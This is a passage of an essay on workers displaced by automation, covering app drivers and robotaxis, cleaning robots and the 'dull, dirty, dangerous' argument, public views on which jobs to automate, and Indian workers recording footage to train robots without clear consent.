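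Waymo created another natural test in 2026 when it took its cars off the freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. If robotaxis take drivers' fares, human drivers in Waymo's cities should have picked up more long trips during that time. But the regulator redacts Waymo's neighbourhood-level trip data, and the companies hold the drivers' records. Since Uber, Lyft and Waymo have most of the evidence, it would be unfair to hold the lack of proof against the Atlanta drivers. Four cities and one year are too little for a firm conclusion, but a gap of five to eight points in every city makes some effect from robotaxis likely.

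### Contractors with car loans

American law treats most app drivers as independent contractors, meaning they are self-employed. Large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but only to employees. Employers pay into unemployment insurance for their employees, and most contractors aren't covered. Severance pay is generally up to the employer, and contractors have no employer to provide it. When the pandemic sharply reduced travel in 2020, Congress had to create a temporary benefit for self-employed people, which ended the following year.

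In September 2026 Uber announced that it would lay off about 3,300 employees, nearly a tenth of its workforce. Gunn (2026), in *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*, connects the layoffs with competition from robotaxis, while Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, says the aim was to reduce layers of management. Whatever the reason, a laid-off American employee can normally claim unemployment insurance, but a driver who loses the same income to robotaxis normally can't.

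Making drivers employees would solve only part of this problem, because severance and notice are meant for a job that ends on a particular day. A driver seldom gets a dismissal letter. Instead, her wait between rides goes from six minutes to nine, then to twelve, and at some point she stops switching on the app. Insurance against a fall in earnings would suit her better.

She also has to provide the car. Suppose she takes $1,000 a week in fares and spends $400 on a car loan, insurance, fuel and repairs. If her fares fall by 7% while her loan payment and other costs stay the same, she loses $70, nearly 12% of the $600 she used to keep. Some drivers instead lease their cars from the ride-hailing companies. Adame (2026) reported in *‘This affects our income’* that such drivers in Massachusetts objected to a proposed state rule that would have limited them to electric cars.

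The app drivers' case is distinct because the company has already passed the risks of the business on to them, not because driving is manual work. The company saves on insurance contributions while they work for it and owes them nothing when it no longer needs them. A freelance translator who loses commissions to a language model has no notice, severance or unemployment insurance either. A city bus driver does much the same physical work as an app driver, but is an employee and often has a union contract. Debt is more typical of drivers than of translators, but a wedding photographer can also owe a lot of money on cameras.

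The company could answer that drivers accepted those terms in exchange for choosing their own hours, which many do value. But Endörfer doubts this kind of consent when it comes from people without savings. Someone with four years left on a car loan can't easily quit when the terms get worse.

It also matters who puts the robots on the road. In San Francisco, passengers book Waymo's cars through Waymo's own app. Waymo has never had any dealings with the drivers, so it resembles the company that sold pears next to Ann's apple stall. In Atlanta and Austin, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which sends drivers their fares and also decides which fares go to a robot. Research described in UCLA Anderson Review found that adding driverless cars to a ride-hailing fleet need not harm the human drivers, and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns the rides. If that is right,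 drivers in Atlanta have a better complaint against Uber than drivers in San Francisco have against Waymo, because Uber could assign the rides differently.

App drivers themselves once took fares from licensed taxi drivers. Uber and Lyft built their market by launching first and seeking regulators' approval afterwards, according to MASSterList, and many New York cabbies were left with huge debts on licences that had lost most of their value. App drivers gained from that competition, but few had any part in Uber's strategy. It is as reasonable to conclude that the cabbies also had a claim as to conclude that app drivers have none now. New York City eventually accepted something like the cabbies' claim, and in 2021 it agreed to guarantee reduced loans for owners of taxi licences while letting Uber keep operating.

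Driverless trucks would affect a different group of drivers. PlusAI, which competes with Aurora and Torc, aims to commercially deploy trucks in 2027 that drive themselves within set conditions, with no human ready to take over, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Sartor and colleagues found trucking to be among the occupations most exposed to robots, so many jobs could be at risk. But many truckers are employees, and some belong to the Teamsters, a union with long experience of bargaining. They would be more likely than app drivers to get notice, unemployment insurance and a negotiated settlement. Truckers who own their trucks are the most like app drivers, and they may owe several times as much on their vehicles.

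### Who gains from slowing robotaxis

Massachusetts drivers have won the clearest political victory so far. In 2025 the state legislature had two rival bills before it, one requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle and the other backed by Waymo, according to a Teamsters press release (2025). The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025) reports a union leader saying that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters. That figure counts the whole workforce, so it describes the worst case.

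In May 2026 Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union, the first union of ride-hailing drivers in the country, according to the governor's office (*Governor Healey, Labor Leaders Celebrate Establishment of First Rideshare Drivers’ Union*, 2026). The governor's office had planned to include a provision in an economic development bill that would in effect have permitted driverless ride services. It dropped the provision after the state's economic development secretary met labour leaders, including some from the drivers' union. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, attributes the decision to their opposition.

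So these drivers did have a say, probably a bigger one than most programmers have, but they won only a delay. The decision keeps Waymo out for now, which also suits Uber and Lyft, but it sets up no fund for drivers who later lose their income. It also leaves passengers who would have liked a robotaxi without one. Drivers in Massachusetts also have benefits and a pay floor of $32.50 an hour, which Curtis (2026), in *Massachusetts Is on Track to Destroy Rideshare*, attacks from the right as ruinous for the industry. A pay floor helps drivers as long as no robot can take the ride, but it makes robots more attractive to any company allowed to use them. The union therefore has good reason both to defend the pay floor and to oppose the permit.

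In New Jersey, Uber asked for protection. Sellers reports that its lobbyists proposed requiring any robotaxi operator to use human drivers for at least 85% of its rides during a three-year pilot, an arrangement Uber calls a "hybrid network". To give 1,500 driverless rides a day, Waymo would have to find drivers for another 8,500, while Uber already has them. Robotaxis account for less than 0.5% of Uber's trips overall, so with a similar mix in New Jersey it could increase their share thirtyfold before reaching the limit. Waymo's easiest way into the state would probably be through Uber's app, and Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, describes the rule as a gate that every rival would have to pass through.

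Drivers would benefit from the rule because most rides would stay with humans for three years. But it wouldn't guarantee any driver's pay, since Uber could sign up more drivers to share the same rides, or lower its rates. Uber has also put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in autonomous driving companies, so it is unlikely to expect human drivers to keep the work permanently. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Manny Pastreich, who leads the service workers' union 32BJ, said that pressure from Uber and labour had helped to delay robotaxis, but he isn't counting on Uber's support to last.

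Drivers need allies with money because lobbying is expensive. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million on lobbying in New York State in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*. An Uber-backed campaign on insurance accounted for $12.7 million of that, so robotaxis were far from the only subject. A proposal that profits Uber can still be good for drivers, but they should ask what will be left for them once Uber no longer needs it.

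The British union GMB wants something closer to compensation. At its conference in June 2026, it called for a law to protect taxi and private-hire drivers from losing jobs or earnings to driverless vehicles, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). It also wants a fund for displaced workers, paid for by a levy on operators, and a legal right to consultation when employers plan to hand tasks to machines. The fund would help even drivers who leave the trade, and operators would probably recover part of the cost from passengers.

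The right to consultation would help private-hire drivers less than it might appear. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", who get the minimum wage and holiday pay but not the redundancy pay that employees get. A consultation law could cover them if it applied to workers and treated Uber as their employer. It still wouldn't bind Waymo, which has no drivers in Britain to consult about losing fares. The levy would apply to both Uber and Waymo.

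### What the public gains, and whether it cancels the drivers' claim

More than 35,000 people die on American roads each year, and the best argument for robotaxis is that they could prevent many of these deaths. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026) cites the most comprehensive study, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers' crash rates, adjusted to match the places where Waymo operates. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

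Waymo scientists carried out the study with outside researchers, so the company had an interest in the result, but small choices of method are unlikely to explain differences this large. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one over the distance in the study. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, so firmer evidence should come soon.

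Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California in that quarter, down from 291 in the previous one. The rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of data, or about one collision for every 20,000 rides. This rate isn't comparable with the police record for human drivers, because the regulator counts any contact, however minor, and people don't report every scraped bumper. Robotaxis also have drawbacks. Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, and researchers at the University of Maryland warn that more robotaxis could increase congestion and waiting times (Maryland Smith Research, *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis*, 2026).

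Robotaxis can offer some passengers more than safety. Blind people can't drive, and those with guide dogs have long complained that human drivers refuse to take them. The US Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in 2025. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse them. Many older people have also given up driving, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes the head of a San Diego seniors' charity, who calls transport "the lifeline of independence for older adults". But a robotaxi can't fold a wheelchair or help someone to the door, so cities have reason to keep some human drivers for disabled passengers.

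If the safety figures hold up, they are a strong argument against banning robotaxis to protect drivers' incomes. Under a ban, some pedestrians would suffer injuries that robotaxis would have prevented, and money can compensate a driver for lost fares far better than it can compensate a pedestrian for losing a leg.

The argument for allowing robotaxis over drivers' objections is also an argument for paying the drivers. When a city knocks down a house to build a road to a hospital, the lives the road will save are a good reason to override the owner's wish to stay, but not to refuse to pay for the house. Similarly, the benefits of robotaxis can outweigh a driver's claim to stop them without weakening the driver's claim to compensation.

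Defenders of competition will reply that no driver has a right to the next fare the way the owner had a right to the house. They are correct that the comparison doesn't prove that drivers have a claim, only that benefits to other people can't cancel a claim if one exists. The claim would have to come from something else, such as Uber's dealings with its drivers or the weak consent of people who couldn't afford to refuse. If pedestrians and passengers are among the main winners, it is hard to see why the operators alone should pay, and some of the money could reasonably come from taxes.

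The Atlanta union's proposal fits this reasoning fairly well. It wants a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for a "driver transition fund" that would provide training and other help. It also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport, which would stop the machines where fares are most reliable. Take a full-time driver who gives 75 rides a week, or 3,900 a year. If robotaxis took all of them, the fund would receive $1,950 to $3,900 a year. App drivers earned about $23 an hour in 2025, according to Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025), or roughly $48,000 for a full-time year before expenses. The fee would replace 4–8% of that. This could pay for a training course, but not for the driver's lost income while she takes it.

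### Work in the depots

Robotaxis need people to clean, charge and inspect them, and some former drivers have taken these jobs. Chauncy Thompson, who used to drive for Lyft, now looks after cars at a depot Lyft runs for Waymo in Nashville. He prefers the new job, partly for its steady hours. Jonathan Baines, who drove for more than ten years, misses the passengers but likes the new work better. Landymore (2026) notes in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that Lyft arranged these interviews, so the two men's views may not be typical. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots describes the work, which includes cleaning up feces, much less favorably. Reist's publication is openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker's account is no more representative than the interviews Lyft arranged.

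Public accounts of these jobs cover the duties in more detail than the wages. If a driver takes in $23 an hour in fares and her car costs take 40% of that, as in the earlier example, she keeps $13.80, so a depot job paying $17 an hour could leave her better off. A depot employee would normally have unemployment insurance too, though a contractor might not. Drivers who fit their driving around school hours or a second job would lose the freedom to choose when to work.

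The larger problem is the number of jobs. A second Nashville depot, Waymo's largest yet, was due to open in October 2026 with only about 70 full-time workers, half of them former app drivers. Boston alone has around 75,000 app drivers, according to GBH (2026), although many drive only part-time. Salvador reports that researchers at George Washington University estimated that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57–76% and shift the remaining ones towards higher wages. Some of the remaining work could also be done abroad. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Senator Ed Markey says the company has admitted using people in the Philippines to provide that help.

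## Cleaning robots and the claim that nobody wants the work

Defenders of robotaxis mostly cite the benefits to passengers and pedestrians, while defenders of cleaning robots often add that the worker benefits too, because the machine takes over a job nobody wants. If this is true, replacing a cleaner should trouble us less than replacing a writer, who probably enjoyed the work. That would reverse the argument that manual and service workers have the stronger complaint about being replaced.

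### What floor robots do, and who mops up after them

Most cleaning robots in use in 2026 are self-driving floor scrubbers. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two kinds at a large European airport, which uses them every day to mop big open areas. The cleaners start the robots, sweep places the machines can't reach, such as under benches, and sometimes clean a floor again after a robot has been over it. The robots avoid collisions well enough, but they tend to stop abruptly near people, who then stop too because they can't tell whether the robot is waiting for them.

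Heathrow's robots have cleaned about 4,800 square metres, roughly two-thirds of a football pitch, alongside 850 human cleaners, according to CleanLink's *Cobot Collaboration May Change Cleaning Team Optics*. The corridors and lobbies of offices and hotels suit the same machines. But even floor care includes sweeping beforehand and mopping the edges by the wall, as CMM's *The Custodian-Robotic Relationship* points out, and a floor scrubber can't make a bed or clean a toilet. A hotel room is more like a home, where clutter has defeated most robots so far. A San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can do better and wants to clean people's houses with them, according to Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*

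Demand for floor robots seems to be growing. Nassco's *Robotic Floor Equipment Plans Double in 2026 as Labor Pressures Persist* (2026) draws on industry data, but Nassco sells floor-care equipment, and many plans never become purchases.

*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) gives the most detailed account of what happens to the cleaners. Kang and Fox spent 20 months at an airport in the American Rust Belt, following staff on their rounds, interviewing managers and holding workshops with 16 janitors. A robot maker had given the airport four floor-scrubbing robots in return for using the airport as a test site. The robots arrived in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when all but about ten of the 79 janitors were on furlough.

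The robots stalled when passengers walked on both sides of them or when a new sign blocked their route, and they often spilled water as they stopped. "It's not little dribbles," one janitor said. A passenger could slip, so somebody had to stop other work and mop. Another janitor complained that the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine. Staff sometimes emptied a robot's tank and took off its scrubbers to keep it from breaking down. The robot could still disinfect the floor with ultraviolet light, but it no longer picked up dirt.

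*Patchwork*, a study of two American workplaces that handle waste, uses the term for the human work that fills the gap between what a machine is supposed to do and what it does. In Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), one of the researchers behind the term describes airport janitors mopping up after robots. The airport is probably the one in the study, so this isn't independent evidence that the problem is common. The robots' maker was also trying out early software there, and newer robots may well spill less. Still, the cleaners whom Brown and colleagues followed also redid some of the robots' work.

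Some cleaners like the machines. Brain Corp (2021), which makes software for floor robots, quotes an airport cleaner called Ana Hernandez, who has named her two scrubbers after Columbus's ships. She says they make her job easier because she can work in another area while they do the floors. The company had an incentive to pick a happy customer, but her account is believable. Hernandez runs her robots herself, which may explain much of the difference between her account and the Rust Belt one. At the Rust Belt airport, only managers had proper training, and a janitor who found a stalled robot had to radio a supervisor. Several janitors there wanted an app that would let them send a robot to a spill.

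Kang and Fox don't report that any janitor lost a job to the robots. Managers told the staff that the machines would support their work and believed this had reassured them, but most of the janitors in the workshops still worried about their jobs. The airport had not returned to its old staffing level. "Instead of bringing a machine, they should have hired two people," one janitor said. As in the German factories, the robots may have harmed people who would otherwise have been hired.

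CMM quotes an industry view that robots take over activities but "do not replace jobs". This can be misleading, because robots can reduce the number of jobs even if no current cleaner loses theirs. If 40 cleaners work eight-hour shifts and robots take over two hours of each, the robots do 80 hours of work a day, as much as ten cleaners. The employer can then cut ten jobs without dismissing anyone by leaving the next ten vacancies unfilled.

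Household appliances give some reason to expect smaller job losses. Riek and Irani (2025) point out in *The Future Is Rosie?* that washing machines and dishwashers did not reduce the time Americans spent on housework, partly because people came to expect cleaner homes. If building owners similarly raise their standards, they may keep more cleaners for the work robots can't do.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

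Roboticists often say that robots should do work that is "dull, dirty and dangerous". Riek, a roboticist, and Irani, who studies technology and labour, trace the idea to Japan and the "3Ks", *kitanai*, *kitsui* and *kiken* (dirty, hard and dangerous), which described jobs that mostly went to migrants and people of low social standing. The English version has "dull" instead of "hard", so it leaves out the physical strain that is much of what is bad about cleaning.

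In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers use the phrase in their title. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed robotics papers published in English between 1980 and 2024, and kept 919 after screening. A program extracted each sentence containing the key words, plus three sentences on either side, and one member of the team noted every definition, job and task in the extracts. Only 25 papers (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer.

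All four researchers work at a robotics institute, so they are hardly hostile to the field. Their finding shows that the phrase has become a standard justification for building robots, and that the people who use it seldom say whose work they mean or how they know what that work is like. It doesn't show that the jobs are better than roboticists think, and a paper on how to steer a drone doesn't need to explain what makes work boring.

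The description "dull, dirty and dangerous" only partly fits cleaners. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, scored 754 American occupations on 21 working conditions from a government database. Housekeeping cleaners were 1.18 standard deviations above average for dullness, but slightly below average for danger (−0.11) and well below it for dirt (−0.78). Yu's measure of dirt covers outdoor work and harsh surroundings, so it suits construction labourers, who score 2.07, better than people who clean hotel bathrooms. Yu also leaves bending, kneeling and standing out of the main index.

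The dullness score combines how repetitive a job is with how little say workers have over their tasks and priorities. An employer could give workers more say immediately, without buying anything, which is close to Riek and Irani's main objection. They accept that robots should clear minefields and toxic waste, but argue that many other jobs are dull or dirty because of how employers run them. Care work can be safe and satisfying if the carer has enough time, proper equipment and decent pay, and a repetitive job is less tedious for someone who controls the pace or can switch between tasks. Employers can leave bad conditions in place because workers who fear dismissal or deportation rarely complain.

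Riek and Irani add that people in stigmatised jobs, such as gravediggers and sanitation workers, usually think well of themselves and their work. The evidence is more mixed than they suggest. Nakajima and colleagues describe pride and comradeship among New York's refuse collectors, but they also cite a study of waste pickers in Bogotá and Durban in which 80% reported repeated harassment by the public.

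The same objection applies to the claim that employers need robots because they can't find staff. Riek and Irani think such shortages usually have causes that technology doesn't touch, such as low pay and overwork. Interviews with unionised hotel room attendants point the same way. The researchers argue that hotels could keep more staff by improving the software that assigns rooms, for example by making workloads fairer and its decisions easier to understand. (Some hotel unions have since won a say over new technology.)

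An office that can't find cleaners at $15 an hour may well find them at $20. But at that wage, a robot that costs the equivalent of $18 an hour is cheaper, just as a pay floor for drivers makes robotaxis more attractive. Better pay is still worth having, but it can also make the job less secure.

### When the work injures people

Riek and Irani's argument is weaker where the work itself causes the harm. American refuse collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate, according to figures in Nakajima and colleagues. Official figures may understate the problem, since some studies estimate that up to 70% of workplace injuries go unrecorded. Higher pay doesn't heal an injured back, but a truck with a mechanical arm spares the crew much of the lifting.

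The workers may take pride in the job and accept the risk for the wage, but a society can still reasonably want fewer people to do it. Their acceptance is weak evidence of consent if they had few other options, as with drivers who can't afford to quit. Somebody also has to consider the 20-year-olds who will take these jobs next and can't yet know what 30 years of lifting will do to them.

The truck also has drawbacks for the crew. It needs only one worker, who sits in the cab with a joystick. Nakajima and colleagues note that this takes away the variety and company that refuse collectors say they enjoy. The workers who used to ride on the back may also lose their jobs.

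Cleaning injures people gradually. Nakajima and colleagues report that service and care work, done largely by women, carries a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders, and that safety research has historically concentrated on industries that employ mostly men. A machine that took over the kneeling and scrubbing would therefore help cleaners a lot. But the floor robots of 2026 mostly clean open floor, which a cleaner can mop standing up, and leave her the space under the benches. If her employer fills the time she saves with more benches and toilets, she may end the day with a sorer back than before.

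### A bad job can still be a bad one to lose

Losing a job can leave a worker worse off even if the job really is miserable. We call a job bad by comparing it with the kind of work people ought to have, but whether losing it is bad depends on what the worker will have next.

Suppose the airport cleaner earns $16 an hour and the work hurts her back. Her best alternative is washing dishes for $13 an hour, which would hurt her back just as much. Although her present job is bad, she would be worse off without it. She might gladly give up the mopping, but she wants the $640 a week it pays.

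The worst jobs may be among the most harmful to lose. People who can find something better tend to leave them, so those who remain often have poor alternatives. Some stay because they like the hours or their colleagues, and they would lose those too. The claim that nobody wants the work is therefore a poor reason to think that the people doing it will be fine without it.

Whether a cleaning robot benefits a cleaner depends on what happens to her income as well as on how much unpleasant work it spares her. If she no longer has to mop but keeps her hours and pay, she gains, as Hernandez seems to have done. But if she loses half her shifts, the benefit goes to her employer, however unpleasant mopping is. The employer could still introduce the robot and compensate her for the lost shifts.

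A society that wants fewer bad jobs can also let them disappear as people retire, so that nobody has to leave early. This is kinder to current cleaners, but it closes a way into work for others, such as recent immigrants, who often start in cleaning because it requires few qualifications and little of the local language.

Bad work also exists outside manual and service jobs. Roosevelt Forward describes contractors in Kenya who remove violent material from the data used to train AI. Software that spared people from looking at such images would be welcome, but a contractor who depended on the wage would lose it, just as the cleaner would. The argument that nobody wants the work gives us a reason to relieve both of them of it, but it doesn't justify treating their lost income as trivial.

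### What Americans think it is wrong to automate

Public opinion might still separate the two kinds of work. In an October 2025 study, the Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations (summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reports that each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, which gives about 25 ratings per occupation. People said whether AI should assist the workers or fully automate their main tasks, first with its current abilities and then if it could outperform humans at a much lower cost.

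Friis and Riley found that, with AI's current abilities, a majority of people supported automation in 30% of the occupations they were asked about. When Friis and Riley asked people to imagine better and cheaper AI, that share rose to 58%. Most resistance therefore seems to be about how well the machine works.

To find the objections that better technology wouldn't remove, the researchers also asked people how strongly they agreed with seven statements, such as that a job should stay off limits to AI however advanced it becomes. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They classed AI as morally repugnant in an occupation if the 95% confidence interval around its average score was entirely above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, met this test. These occupations include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, and tend to involve care, emotional work,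 public speaking or spiritual leadership.

Neither summary gives a score for cleaners or drivers. Harvard's lists cashiers and conveyor operators as jobs where the public would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver. Cleaning and driving are more like these jobs than like therapy, so the public would probably accept automating them too. But Friis and Riley asked about AI rather than robots, and people may feel differently about a machine that comes into their hotel room.

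People's views on which jobs to automate don't follow the division between manual or service work and knowledge work. People consider childcare, an in-person service, off limits, but they accept the automation of data entry, which is knowledge work. Search marketing, another knowledge job, scored only 2.31, according to Search Engine Journal.

These answers help show which bans would be popular and where customers would refuse a machine, but they are much weaker evidence about what anyone owes the displaced worker. In one of the seven statements, people say they would feel betrayed if they discovered AI in the job. A patient might feel this way about an AI that replaced a therapist, but the feeling concerns a wrong to the patient rather than to the therapist. A person could find an AI priest appalling and have no view on whether the priest it replaced should get a pension.

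Respondents are also mostly judging other people's jobs. Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs but not theirs, survey shows* reports a poll in which Americans expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, though not their own. Most would be comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots at the self-checkout. A stock clerk needs the wage as much as a cashier does, so the difference probably has more to do with what customers see. Many cleaners also work at night, when few customers see them.

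A survey could test the moral question more directly by varying only the job of the person replaced. Some respondents would read that an airport replaces a cleaner with a machine and dismisses her with a month's pay. Others would read the same about a programmer with the same savings, age and prospects. If people judged the cleaner's dismissal to be worse, they would be drawing the distinction that her defenders need. They would still have to justify it with some reason other than the claim that nobody wants to mop floors.

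## Whose work trained the machines: garment workers, writers and programmers

A growing number of manual workers supply the data that robots learn from, and few programmers designed AI. In 2026 tailors, packers and shopkeepers in India worked with cameras strapped to their heads so that robots could learn from their hand movements, and many didn't know this was the purpose. The argument for the airport cleaner rests on the mistaken assumption that programmers helped build the machines that replace them and manual workers didn't.

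### Why robots need to see what workers see

The developers of language models could start from the text that people had already put on the internet. Nobody had built up a similar store of hand movements. Robots weld and spray-paint well, but they struggle to stitch cloth or feel for a phone in a handbag, as The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) explains. To teach them such skills, developers have four main sources of data:

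- *Remote control.* A person steers a robot through the task while a computer records what the robot senses and does. The data fit the robot exactly, but every hour of recording ties up a robot and an operator.
- *Hand-held grippers.* A person does the task with a claw like the robot's. At Objectways, a data company in the southern Indian city of Karur, a man uses such claws to screw bottle lids on and off, about 100 times over.
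- *Simulation.* A virtual robot practises in a virtual room. This is cheap, but simulated objects don't weigh, bend or slip quite as real ones do.
- *First-person recording.* A worker wears a camera and does the usual job. The industry calls the result "egocentric data".

First-person recording is a cheap way to capture real work, though a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. In Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, explains that developers note how the objects in a video move and how the joints of the hand bend, then train the robot on that. They need varied videos as well as many of them. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to pick up the steel plates common in India but would smash an American ceramic one. Objectways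 therefore also pays Americans to film their own housework.

Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage over two to three years. If the lower spending figure goes with the lower number of hours, and the higher with the higher, buyers will pay $15 to $50 per hour of footage. That price has to cover cameras, labelling and the seller's profit, so a worker couldn't expect to receive all of it.

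### What two garment businesses told their workers

In the spring of 2026, two unrelated companies that make clothes near Delhi, Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global Industries, had workers wear head cameras from Egolab.AI. Pearl Apparel employs 500 to 600 people. Pearl Global has more than 30,000 workers in several countries and supplies brands such as Zara and Gap. Two teenagers had founded Egolab.AI that January, and an American firm, Build AI, bought it in March.

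The India Forum bases its account on interviews with 20 workers. Personnel staff at Pearl Apparel said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would raise pay. A personnel manager there said that senior management had never explained the cameras, so the department told workers they were for training future staff. At Pearl Global, a supervisor told a young tailor, Sonu Kumar, only that the recordings were for "training". Other Pearl Global workers told Scroll that the visitors who handed out the cameras wanted to know what people did during their shifts and for how long. According to the workers, nobody mentioned robots.

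The explanation about shifts was partly true, and the workers who suspected surveillance or AI were also right. In exchange for the footage, Egolab offered factories a free report on how their workers spent their time. In its sample report, Egolab put the cost of idle time at about 33,000 rupees a day and noted that workers gathered near one camera wearer in the early afternoon.

Workers at both factories got a carton of mango drink on top of their normal wages. The two reports differ on other details. Workers told The India Forum that the recording lasted two weeks, that they worked eight-hour shifts, and that their monthly wage of 15,108 rupees rose to 18,500 in April. Workers told Scroll that the recording began in the first week of April and that they worked 12-hour shifts for 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month. The longer hours may explain the higher pay. None of these differences affects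 what the workers say about consent.

Egolab disputes what the workers say about consent. Its documents describe them as volunteers who can withdraw at any time. Its head of business operations, Arnav Kabra, told Scroll that it had obtained consent at Pearl Global "in our own way", but didn't explain how. Egolab also says that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Workers who opened the cameras and played the memory cards on their phones heard their own conversations, but both accounts could be true if Egolab edits the footage later. Neither garment business answered the reporters' questions. Egolab says its customers include Tesla and Boston Dynamics, but there is no public evidence that footage from these two factories has trained any particular robot.

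It is also unclear whether the Pearl businesses received money as well as reports. A Guardian investigation of Indian factories, summarised by the campaign network GoodElectronics, found that factories were paid for taking part while workers received nothing extra. The data companies replied that they had permission from the factories' management. But a manager can consent only to what belongs to the factory, and that probably does not include a tailor's conversations or a record of how she moves her hands.

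The workers resisted in small ways. They complained of heat and headaches, left the cameras off after going to the toilet, or kept removing them to make the footage useless. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that nobody had worn a camera for a whole shift. In the same weeks, strikes over wages spread through the area, and more than a thousand Pearl Global workers refused to enter the factory until the company agreed to pay the new minimum wage. The recording stopped soon afterwards at both businesses. The strikes weren't about the cameras and nobody has explained why the trial ended, but the footage can't have been very useful when workers kept taking the cameras off.

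Other Indian workers have had similar experiences. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, packs aprons at a factory in Karur for $90 a month. She had worn a camera three times before NPR told her it was recording her hands to train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. Pronto, an Indian platform for household help, has had its workers film themselves washing dishes and folding laundry in customers' homes, according to a media report cited in SFLC.in's *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI*. The Human Rights Research Center notes that Pronto's privacy rules all concern the customer, though the worker wears the camera.

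### People who knew, and got paid

Some contributors know what their recordings are for. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes for 250 rupees an hour, a little over $2, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked, adding that she might get a robot herself. Kirubakaran packs aprons about nine hours a day, six days a week, so her $90 a month comes to roughly 40 cents an hour, whether or not she wears a camera. Sriramyachandra earns at least five times as much an hour for recording her chores.

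The American staffing company Instawork told stallholders in a Bengaluru market that their footage would train robots. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, spoke to several who had also heard that those robots might one day do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor who owns a shop in the market, said of training a robot that might replace her, "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now." Pay started at 300 rupees an hour but fell to 200 for most of the vendors within days, without warning, and they had no written contract. Instawork says that contributors see the rate before they accept, and that they can withdraw and ask it to delete their data. None of the workers Kava interviewed knew of any such process.

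### What is wrong with training your own replacement

An older robot helps to separate the possible wrongs. In 2012 Rethink Robotics began selling Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that a worker could teach by moving its arms through a task and pressing a button. The company compared it to an eager apprentice that would free people for more interesting work. But a master who trains an apprentice usually keeps the job, whereas each demonstration to Baxter made the worker easier to replace.

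One argument in the philosophy of robotics is that a worker can suffer two harms if managers say a robot will only assist her, but it learns her skills and takes her job. She loses her work, and she has been deceived. The managers needn't have lied. When Danish manufacturers tried out robot arms alongside their staff, the experiments took from three months to two years, and some managers regretted starting. A firm that can't tell whether automation will succeed may sincerely promise that nobody will lose a job, and turn out to be wrong. Before asking workers for help, it should therefore tell them that they could lose their jobs and that their effort could come to nothing.

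By this standard, Kirubakaran and the workers near Delhi were treated worse than Baxter's teachers, who at least knew they were teaching a robot. If their accounts are right, they were wronged even if no robot ever sews a shirt, because they would have had reason to refuse had they known. Kumar said he would have preferred not to wear the camera. The insurer's programmer could be wronged in the same way if his manager asked him to write a full guide to the billing software, saying it was for new colleagues, and then gave it to the coding system that replaces him.

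Telling people the truth removes the deception, and paying them answers the complaint that somebody took something valuable for a carton of juice. Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader who spoke to Kava, thinks this still isn't enough. He points to a 1982 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised poverty as a form of force, and argues that a street vendor's agreement doesn't make the arrangement legitimate.

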